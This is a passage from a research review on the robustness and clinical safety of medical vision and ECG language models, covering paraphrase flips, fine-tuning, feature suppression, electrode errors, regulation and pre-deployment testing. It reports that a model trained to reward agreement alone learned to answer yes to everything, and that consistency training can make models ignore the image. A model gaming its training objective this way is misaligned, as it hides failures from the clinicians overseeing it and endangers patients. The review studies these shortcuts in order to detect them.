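The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains small additions to it. They put these additions in five of the language model's 34 layers, where they amounted to 0.1% of its parameters, and trained them on only 500 pairs of questions. On 158 Boston questions, the number with a flip fell from 23 to 7. Correct answers fell from 133 to 130, a difference that could easily be chance. On 250 questions about X-rays from Valencia, half with the answer yes and half with the answer no, the share with a flip fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4%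 to 69.4%. The model had trained only on Boston X-rays, so some of the benefit carried over to another hospital.

In PSF-Med, Sadanandan and Behzadan compared this small, targeted fine-tune with a full one that put additions in all 34 layers. Each table cell gives accuracy, then flips per paraphrase. The untrained model's Boston flip rate is higher than the 4.8% given earlier from the paper's appendix.

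| Version of MedGemma-4B | Boston | Valencia (PadChest) | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 88.3% / 6.7% | 59.0% / 13.1% | 57.2% / 12.7% |
| Targeted | 89.9% / 4.2% | 82.1% / 7.5% | 74.7% / 8.5% |
| Full | 84.3% / 3.3% | 40.0% / 10.3% | 53.5% / 5.8% |

The full fine-tune had the fewest flips in Boston and Hanoi, but it answered only 40.0% of the Valencia questions correctly, compared with 82.1% for the targeted fine-tune. A hospital that compared only their flips in Boston would therefore choose the less accurate model. Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that the full fine-tune memorised patterns in the text.

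The 82.1% may also overstate the targeted fine-tune's accuracy. *Consistent but Dangerous* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), a related study, used 861 Valencia questions on which the right answer was yes 81% of the time. If the larger set is similar, a model that always said yes would score about as well as the targeted fine-tune. The three-point gain on the balanced Valencia questions is a more believable estimate of the targeted fine-tune's improvement. The full fine-tune is weak either way, because it got 41.5% of the 861 questions right and so must have missed almost half of the findings that were present, if not more.

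### Suppressing one internal feature

Sadanandan and Behzadan also tried to reduce flips without retraining, by suppressing the feature in MedGemma-4B that seemed to respond to formal wording. For each input, they measured the feature's strength and subtracted its contribution at layer 17.

| Version, on 4,407 Boston questions | Questions with a flip | Accuracy | Same answer with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
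| Unchanged | 15.6% | 78.2% | 66.4% |
| Feature suppressed | 10.8% | 76.9% | 63.1% |
| Question in standard form | 12.4% | 77.6% | 65.9% |
| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% | 62.4% |

Suppression reduced flips by 31% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. It added about 12 milliseconds to an answer time of 624 milliseconds. Suppressing an unrelated feature of similar strength had almost no effect, so the improvement probably didn't come from simply disturbing that layer. The model also kept its answer less often when the image was blank, so it did not become more stable by relying less on the X-ray. On the Valencia X-rays, flips fell by 20%, from 42.4% of questions to 33.8%.

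The feature's meaning is less clear. PSF-Med classes questions of the form "Does this show X?" as casual and reports that they barely activate the feature, with values of 0 to 50. The paper on targeted fine-tuning, by the same researchers, reports a value of 296 for "Does this show pneumothorax?" and concludes that the feature distinguishes questions about presence from questions about ruling something out. If that is right, suppressing the feature could make it harder for the model to tell "Is there a pneumothorax?" from "Can you rule out a pneumothorax?" Anyone using this method would need to test it on both kinds of question.

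It also requires access to the model's internal activity, which the makers of most commercial models don't provide. The feature is specific to one model, so a developer would have to search for a counterpart in any other.

### One standard question, or a vote over several

Rewriting questions into a standard form requires no access to the model's internals. Sadanandan and Behzadan used a dictionary of 14 findings and their synonyms to rewrite each question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" For example, "Big heart?" and "Is there radiographic evidence of cardiomegaly?" become the same question. Flips fell by 21% and accuracy by 0.6 points.

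This improvement is surprisingly small. The model always chose the most probable token, so it should have given identical answers whenever the dictionary made two wordings identical. The remaining flips must mostly come from wordings that the dictionary missed or matched to different findings. The dictionary left 12% of questions unchanged, and one unmatched paraphrase is enough to produce a flip. A better dictionary, or a language model that rewrote the questions, might remove many more flips.

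The rewriting can also change what the doctor asked. The dictionary turns a question about "fluid buildup" into one about pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, but the doctor may have meant fluid inside the lungs, which has different causes and treatment. Every wording would then get the same answer, but to a question the doctor didn't ask. Showing the doctor the rewritten question would make this mistake easier to catch.

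In voting, the software asks the same question in several wordings, say five, and returns the most common answer. This reinforces whatever answer the model already tends to give about that patient. If each wording independently has a 10% chance of a wrong answer, three or more of the five will be wrong only 0.9% of the time. But if that chance is 60%, the vote will be wrong 68% of the time.

Errors on different wordings are also not independent, so the real gain from voting would be smaller. There appears to be no published test of voting over wordings for medical images or ECGs. In the closest test, Faghih and colleagues took a small model's most common result across wordings of general-knowledge questions, and its score did not change. Voting would also take about five times as much computing.

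Disagreement among the votes may be more useful than the majority answer. If a model answers yes to three wordings of a question and no to two, the software could abstain and refer the case to a doctor. Combining votes from different models might also help, because the questions that cause flips differ so much from model to model. But agreement doesn't show that an answer is based on the image, since a model that ignores the image can give the same answer to every wording.

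### When training rewards agreement alone

The first version of the targeted fine-tune trained the model for agreement without the accuracy terms. Within one pass through the training data, the model learned to answer yes to every question. This left almost no disagreement to penalise, but accuracy dropped to chance.

Adding the correct answers to the training prevented this collapse, but it doesn't guarantee that the model uses the image, because the wording of a question can also help to predict the correct answer. In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan counted the answers that stayed the same for every wording and when they removed the image. On 98 Boston questions, these made up 25.5% of answers from the original MedGemma-4B, 58.2% after targeted fine-tuning and 78.6% after full fine-tuning.

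Part of that rise is automatic, because the group excludes questions whose answers flip and so grows whenever flips become rarer. A fairer measure is the share of all answers that stay the same without the image, whether or not they flip when the question is reworded. The table gives this share, calculated from the study's counts, and adds LLaVA-Rad, with 78 questions.

| Model | Questions with a flip | Same answer without the image |
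|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 42.9% | 55.1% |
| Targeted fine-tune | 20.4% | 65.3% |
| Full fine-tune | 4.1% | 80.6% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 30.8% | 79.5% |
| LLaVA-Rad, fine-tuned | 21.8% | 67.9% |

About half of these questions have the answer yes. A model that answered every question correctly with the image, and always gave the same default answer without it, would therefore keep about 50% of its answers when the image was removed. The original MedGemma was close to 50%, and each step of fine-tuning moved it further away. LLaVA-Rad instead became more dependent on the image, and its answers flipped less often. Consistency training can therefore make a model ignore the image, but it doesn't always, and flip rates can't be used to tell whether it has.

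Accuracy may not reveal that a model is ignoring the image either. On the Valencia questions, when the targeted fine-tune's answers were stable across rewordings, it was right 99.6% of the time if the answer stayed the same without the image, but only 26.1% of the time if the answer changed. The correct answer was so often yes that a model could score very well by defaulting to yes. The model's confidence did not expose the problem, since it tended to be high for answers that did not depend on the image.

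The simplest check is to run the same balanced set of questions without the image before and after training. Repeating the check during training shows when a shortcut appears. This takes one extra run per question. A rise like MedGemma's justifies a follow-up test using X-rays from patients for whom the opposite answer is correct.

Sadanandan and Behzadan propose training the model with a reward for giving the same answer across wordings, but only when that answer differs from the one it gives without the image. They have not tested this, and it could reward wrong answers. For example, if the model is asked whether a patient has a disease and answers "no" without the image, it could earn the reward for a healthy patient only by answering "yes". It may be safer to train on pairs of patients with opposite findings, rewarding the model when its answer stays the same across wordings and changes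 between patients.

An ECG-language model trained with missing leads needs the same swap test, plus one that removes only the lead that the question depends on.

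## What robustness scores leave open about safety in clinical use

A model that passed every rewording, missing-lead and swap test could still be unsafe in a hospital. To argue from "stable on a benchmark" to "safe to use", a developer has to assume that:

- the changes in the test resemble the ones that occur in practice
- stability on average protects the patients at risk
- a stable answer is a correct one
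- the clinician or patient will catch the errors that remain.

If any of these assumptions is false, a good robustness score is weak evidence of safety.

### How real recordings go wrong

A typical missing-lead test blanks a lead in an otherwise clean recording. In practice, all twelve traces may be present but some may be wrong. In *A Study of the Frequency of Lead Reversal*, Ramadurai, Varadarajan and colleagues (2025) screened 1,000 ECGs at a hospital in Chennai and repeated the suspicious ones under supervision. They confirmed that staff had swapped electrodes in 15 of the 1,000 (1.5%). The ECG machine's software flagged none of the 15. *Simulating Arbitrary Electrode Reversals in Standard 12-Lead ECG* cites earlier studies that found swaps in 0.4% of ECGs in ordinary clinical settings and 4% in intensive care, so the mistake may be most common where patients are sickest.

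In eight of the 15 Chennai cases, staff had swapped the left-arm and left-leg electrodes. This exchanges leads I and II and inverts lead III, so a heart axis of θ appears as 60° − θ. A normal axis of +46° then appears as +14°, which is also normal. But left deviation at −56° appears as right deviation at +116°.

The overall rate of electrode errors is probably higher than 1.5%. Ramadurai and colleagues excluded unreadable recordings and looked for signs of error on the trace, such as inverted waves. Electrodes a few centimetres out of place may not produce these signs. They found no ECGs with chest electrodes at the wrong height, but in *Accuracy of ECG chest electrode placements by paramedics* (Gregory, Lodge and colleagues, 2019), only three of 52 paramedics placed all the chest electrodes on a volunteer within 19 millimetres of the correct position.

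Such errors can falsely suggest disease or hide it. Ramadurai and colleagues warn that placing the V1 and V2 electrodes too high can mimic a heart attack on an ECG. *Myocardial Infarction Simulated From Improper Telemetry (MISFIT)* reports the opposite effect in one of ten volunteers, whose ECG showed an old heart attack but looked normal after the researchers moved the chest electrodes up one rib space.

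Noise is more common than swapped electrodes, at least in ambulances. In *Assessment of the Technical Interpretability of Prehospital ECGs*, Duval, Douillet and Savary (2026) checked 149 ECGs that French crews had sent to a dispatch centre, and 47.0% met all the technical criteria. One criterion was a normal change in wave height across the chest leads, which heart disease can also disturb. When they dropped that criterion and excluded patients with certain heart conditions, 73.7% of the remaining 118 ECGs passed. Interference affected 13.6% of the 118, and 9.3% had an unstable baseline.

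The quality of recordings that people make themselves varies just as much. In *Telephone training to improve ECG quality in remote screening for atrial fibrillation*, software tagged 3.7% of 1.13 million recordings as poor. In *Accuracy and clinical relevance of the single-lead Apple Watch electrocardiogram*, 18.6% of first recordings were poor, but only 4.7% were poor after a third attempt. If a model's output prompted users to record again, they would therefore often get a usable recording within minutes.

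Even two good recordings of the same patient can lead to different answers. Hamada, Amemiya and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Variability and Influence of Measurement Conditions of AI‐Based Atrial Fibrillation Risk*, studied a program built into a commercial ECG machine. It estimates, on a four-level scale, the risk that a patient with a normal rhythm has intermittent atrial fibrillation, and it isn't a language model. The program always gave the same level when the team reanalysed a stored recording. But when they compared two recordings made within four minutes of each other, the level differed in 76 of 149 patients (51%), though by more than one level in only seven.

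A doctor who repeats a question may also repeat the ECG, so a benchmark that reuses one file for every wording would miss this kind of instability. Hamada and colleagues also report that moving the chest electrodes up or down by one rib space often changed the risk by two or three levels. Agreement with the standard recording, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.47 with the electrodes moved up and 0.33 with them moved down, but it was also 0.47 when the team repeated the standard recording about 15 minutes later. With only 30 people, the effect of moving the electrodes is hard to separate from ordinary variation.

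### Sixty missed arteries and a 0.6-point fall in accuracy

Suppose a hospital runs a model on ECGs from 10,000 patients with chest pain, 200 of whom have a blocked coronary artery. With complete recordings, the model correctly reports a blockage in 180 of the 200 and wrongly reports a blockage in 490 of the other 9,800. When the same chest lead is missing from every recording, the model's answer changes to "no" for 60 of the 180 patients whose blockages it had detected, and all its other answers stay the same.

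| Measure | Complete ECG | Lead missing |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked arteries missed | 20 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 94.9% | 94.3% |
| Sensitivity (share of blocked arteries found) | 90% | 60% |
| Risk of a blocked artery after a "no" | 1 in 467 | 1 in 117 |

Accuracy falls by only 0.6 points, while sensitivity falls by 30. Specificity, the share of patients without a blockage who correctly get a "no", stays at 95%. If π is the share of patients with a blocked artery, then:

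change in accuracy = π × change in sensitivity + (1 − π) × change in specificity

Here π is 0.02, so a 30-point loss of sensitivity lowers accuracy by 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points. If the missing lead also removed 60 of the 490 false alarms, accuracy would stay at 94.9% even though the model missed 60 more blocked arteries.

Rewording can do the same damage. A paraphrase that changed those 60 alarms to "no" would have a flip rate of 0.6%, lower than any model's in the main results of PSF-Med. The affected patients would also share a feature, such as an infarct that shows mainly in one lead, so an average over all patients would make the problem look smaller than it is for them.

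The example assumes that the lead is missing from every recording, as it would be with a device that never records it. If it were missing from only 1.5% of them, about as often as staff swapped electrodes in Chennai, the fault would affect 150 ECGs. About three of those patients would have a blocked artery, and the model would miss roughly one more of them than usual. To estimate the danger, a hospital needs to know both how often a fault happens and how much it worsens the model's performance.

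### When the steady answer is wrong

Giving the same reply to a question every time is perfectly stable, and on one set of hospital ECGs it would also have been more accurate than any of the general models tested. In *Performance of Vision-Enabled Large Language Models in Image-Based Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, Soubh (2026) gave six general models images of 70 ECGs from consecutive patients on a heart rhythm ward in Göttingen and asked nine questions about each. ChatGPT-5 did best, with 78.3% of answers correct. Always giving the most common answer to each question would have scored 79% without finding a single abnormality.

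The models came close to doing this on some of the most urgent questions. They missed 11 to 14 of the 14 ECGs with signs of poor blood supply to the heart, and 8 or 9 of the 9 with atrial fibrillation. Copilot and Claude Sonnet 4 answered "no" to the blood-supply question for all 70 patients.

These results come from a small sample and from models tested in July and August 2025, so they are a poor guide to current models. The ward also records ECGs at 50 millimetres per second, while Duval and colleagues treat 25 as standard. At the higher speed every wave is twice as wide, so a model that assumed the standard speed would read a normal QRS complex of 90 milliseconds as 180. The prompt stated the speed, but ChatGPT-4 still reported a conduction block, which widens the QRS complex, in 41 of the 45 patients without one. A misread speed could explain those errors, but it would also make PR intervals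 look longer, and the model rarely reported a long PR interval.

Soubh also tested PULSE, the ECG image model that cardiologists rated alongside ECG-R1, with two sets of instructions. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 64.4% with long, structured instructions and 69.2% with a one-sentence request. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The scoring also differed, because under the short request any finding that PULSE did not mention counted as absent.

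Stelling, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*, measured consistency directly in newer models. They gave five models the same 13 ECGs five times and calculated kappa across the repeated answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Average kappa across runs |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 5.0 | 64.9% | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.6% | 0.51 |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 64.4% | 0.61 |
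| Grok 4.1 | 58.2% | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.3% | 0.73 |

The most consistent model was also the least accurate, so a stable answer can't be assumed to be correct. ChatGPT-5.3 did fairly well on both measures, so a model can be reasonably consistent and accurate at the same time.

ERNIE's kappa was near zero, meaning that two of its answers about the same ECG agreed hardly more often than two about different ECGs. The model may therefore have reached the highest accuracy mostly by giving common answers, whatever the ECG showed. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 75.6%, more than any of the five models. However, kappa is unreliable when nearly all the answers are the same, and the test used only 13 ECGs.

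*Comparative evaluation of multimodal large language models for diagnostic accuracy*, a prospective study of children's ECGs, reports positive likelihood ratios close to 1. This ratio is sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, so a value of 1 means that a "yes" does not change the odds of disease. The study measured accuracy and did not test whether the models' answers improved care.

### Whether a doctor would catch the error

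Akar, Kokulu and Sert (2026), in *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, compared doctors and AI on 36 ECGs from patients referred for emergency angiography, an X-ray examination of the coronary arteries. Angiography had found a blocked artery in 24 of them. One of the AI systems, Queen of Hearts, is a network trained specifically to detect blocked arteries. The table gives the majority verdict of five readers for the doctors and of five runs for each of the two general models.

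| Reader | Blocked arteries missed (of 24) | False alarms (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Queen of Hearts | 1 | 4 |
| Emergency specialists | 8 | 1 |
| Emergency residents | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 11 | 1 |

Specialists who missed a third of the blocked arteries would be an unreliable check on a model. The study's significance tests also imply that the specialists' majority, the residents' majority and Gemini all missed the one artery that Queen of Hearts missed. Only ChatGPT caught it. One case proves little, but it shows why a hospital cannot multiply the two error rates to estimate how often the specialists and the model would both miss a blocked artery. If the errors were independent, the specialists and Queen of Hearts would both miss 1/24 × 8/24, or 1.4%, of blocked arteries, but in this sample they both missed 1 of 24, or 4.2%.

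A doctor also could not rely on a model's stated confidence to spot wrong answers. Gemini's median confidence was 95% for both right and wrong answers. ChatGPT's was 75% for right answers and 71% for wrong ones.

The doctors in this study did not see the models' answers, so the study cannot show how they would have reacted. Earlier work suggests that doctors do not always use good advice well. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no more accurately with AI than without it, and less accurately than the AI alone.

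### Whether a patient would catch it

In a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public in the UK invented medical scenarios and asked what kind of care each scenario called for and which conditions might be responsible. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

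| Stage | Relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% to 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% |

Missing inputs accounted for part of the first drop. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 the participant's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of the 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

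The second drop came from how participants used the replies. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. Participants' final answers were only slightly better, with 38.7% of the conditions relevant. Compared with the people who used a model, the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition and chose the right kind of care about as often.

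Two participants described a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in very similar messages, and it told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a key warning sign, so the model was not changing its advice in response to a paraphrase. Its failure was giving the first participant reassuring advice without finding out how the headache had started.

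Neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on MedQA questions about the same conditions when fewer than 20% of participants gave a correct answer. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to those of real people. Robustness tests that use a language model to write the paraphrases may also fail to predict results with real users, because real users omit information as well as reword questions.

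The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were not ill, so they lacked a real patient's worry and could not notice another symptom.

### The comparison with ordinary care

Doctors are also inconsistent, and a hospital that rejects an imperfect model still relies on them. In Akar and colleagues' study, agreement (kappa) was 0.40 among the five specialists and 0.09 among the five residents. Across five runs, it was 0.49 for ChatGPT and 0.24 for Gemini. This slightly favours the models, because it compares disagreement between different doctors with variation within one model. A fairer test would have each doctor reread the same ECGs some weeks later.

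How much doctors disagree also depends on the question. The two cardiologists who provided the correct answers for Soubh agreed on 97.3% of them, with a kappa of 0.80 to 1.00 depending on the category. They measured intervals on the trace and applied fixed limits, such as a QRS complex longer than 120 milliseconds. The emergency doctors had to give a yes-or-no verdict on difficult ECGs, many of which only resembled those of patients with a blocked artery. MIT CSAIL found with MedPerturb that clinicians also change their recommendations when a case is presented in a different format.

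The standard of existing care can be low. Akar and colleagues cite a study of 2,486 patients in which 136 (5.5%) had a completely blocked artery, and cardiologists recognised only 49% of those from the ECG by the usual criteria. The model in the worked example still found 60% with one lead missing, so it might find more blocked arteries than the cardiologists did. However, ordinary care also uses the patient's symptoms, blood tests and repeat ECGs.

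The strongest results in favour of AI come from written cases. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 cases that nurses had written. Family physicians rated the answers without knowing who or what had produced them. The clinicians scored lower than the models in nine of 11 categories. On the severity of possible harm, where 5 is safest, the clinicians averaged 3.16 and the models averaged 4.29 to 4.68.

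The gap is large even after the researchers removed the clinicians' poorest answers. But more than half of the clinicians had less than a year's experience, and they wrote by hand in a workshop. Every model received the same complete text as the clinicians, so the study did not test the step where Bean and colleagues' participants lost so much information.

Doctors' inconsistency is therefore a good reason not to demand perfection from a model, but it does not show that adding the model would help. To find out, a hospital has to compare doctors with and without the model, on the same patients and with the same faulty recordings. Cardiologists rated ECG-R1 highly, but they were rating the quality of its reports, not what doctors did after reading them.

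Inconsistency among doctors also has one advantage, because a second doctor may catch what the first missed. A model that always chooses the most probable token will instead repeat its mistake each time someone asks the same question about the same ECG.

### What the law requires

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, but not software that analyses a medical image or a signal such as an ECG. An ECG-language model sold for diagnosis therefore falls under the device rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA advised makers of AI-enabled devices to test them on data that represent the intended patients, report results for subgroups and plan how to monitor performance after sale. Such guidance does not bind developers.

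In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people use them. Developers must also state a system's accuracy in its instructions. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

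Neither Article 15 of the EU AI Act nor the US exemption mentions paraphrases or missing leads. The EU wording on faults and inconsistencies is broad enough to cover both, but it sets no maximum flip rate, minimum sensitivity or list of leads to remove. A developer could report a 0.6-point fall in accuracy as evidence of robustness unless an assessor asked for the number of missed arteries.

### A test set for use before deployment

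Researchers have already proposed or used most of the parts of a better test. A hospital could combine them like this:

| Part | What it contains | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Local recordings | Consecutive ECGs, including noisy ones | Missed cases for each urgent diagnosis, beside the score of a fixed reply |
| Repeats | The same question five times, and two ECGs from one patient minutes apart | Changes that occur without any rewording |
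| Wordings | Questions that local staff have typed, with clinicians' checks that they are equivalent | Any-paraphrase flip rate, and true alarms lost |
| Faults | Each lead removed in turn, common swaps, and moved electrodes | True alarms lost, and requests for a new recording |
| Grounding | Another patient's ECG with the opposite correct answer | Share of answers that change |
| Users | Doctors or patients with and without the model | Accuracy of their final decisions |

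Stelling and colleagues argue for repeated runs, and Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real users before any public release. Ramadurai and colleagues propose that ECG software screen for swapped electrodes, so a model should get credit on the test for reporting a swap.

Software can create most of these faults from existing recordings and imitate swapped electrodes by exchanging or inverting traces. Moved electrodes are harder to imitate because no formula gives the exact trace from a different spot on the chest. Hamada and colleagues solved this by attaching 26 electrodes to each person at the start and switching the cables between recordings.

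Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation of ECG Representations Must Be Fixed* that an ECG encoder with random weights matched the best pretrained encoders on many tasks when they trained only a simple classifier on its output. They recommend a random encoder as a baseline, and a developer could swap one into an ECG-language model to see how much the trained encoder adds. Berger and colleagues also point out that the usual ECG benchmarks, including PTB-XL, consist mostly of labels for rhythm and wave shape. ECG-QA inherits this limit, so a good score on it is little evidence about other uses, such as detecting structural heart disease.

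The test needs enough patients with the dangerous condition. Suppose the model correctly reports a blocked artery on 300 ECGs and still reports all 300 after a lead is removed. The hospital can then be about 95% confident that removing the lead loses less than 1% of correct reports, because a true loss of 1% would leave all 300 unchanged only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With 30 ECGs, the same result would only rule out a loss of more than about 10%. If 5.5% of patients with chest pain have a blocked artery, a hospital would need more than 5,400 of these patients to find 300 blocked arteries, so several hospitals would probably have to pool their recordings.

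The hospital should also set its pass marks before it sees the results, and limit how often the model may abstain, since abstaining can delay treatment.

### Monitoring after deployment

Monitoring cannot replace these tests, because a fault that causes about one extra missed artery per 10,000 ECGs is too rare for a hospital to notice in its own statistics. But monitoring can show whether conditions have changed since the test.

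The most basic thing to record is which model produced each answer. Soubh had to drop Grok-4 from the study because the platform had sent some of its queries to ChatGPT-4 without telling users. A hospital whose queries were redirected this way would be relying on test results for a different model. Rerunning a fixed set of ECGs and questions every week, and after every update, would help reveal such a switch.

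The hospital should also log flat leads, noise, suspected swaps and requests for new recordings. Duval and colleagues considered it acceptable if 85% of ECGs passed each of their main quality checks. They chose that figure for practical reasons rather than from evidence about patients, but a ward could use a similar figure to decide when to retrain staff. Gregory and colleagues suggest that paramedics leave the chest electrodes in place on arrival so that hospital staff can check their positions. Those checks would also help explain a wrong answer from the model.

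If doctors send only the patients with a "yes" for angiography, the hospital will learn about false alarms but little about the blocked arteries that the model missed. It therefore needs to follow up a random sample of patients who got a "no", using later ECGs, blood tests and readmissions. In the worked example, 80 of the 9,390 patients with a "no" had a blocked artery after the lead went missing. A random sample of 1,000 of them would include about nine patients with a blocked artery, compared with about two when the recordings were complete.
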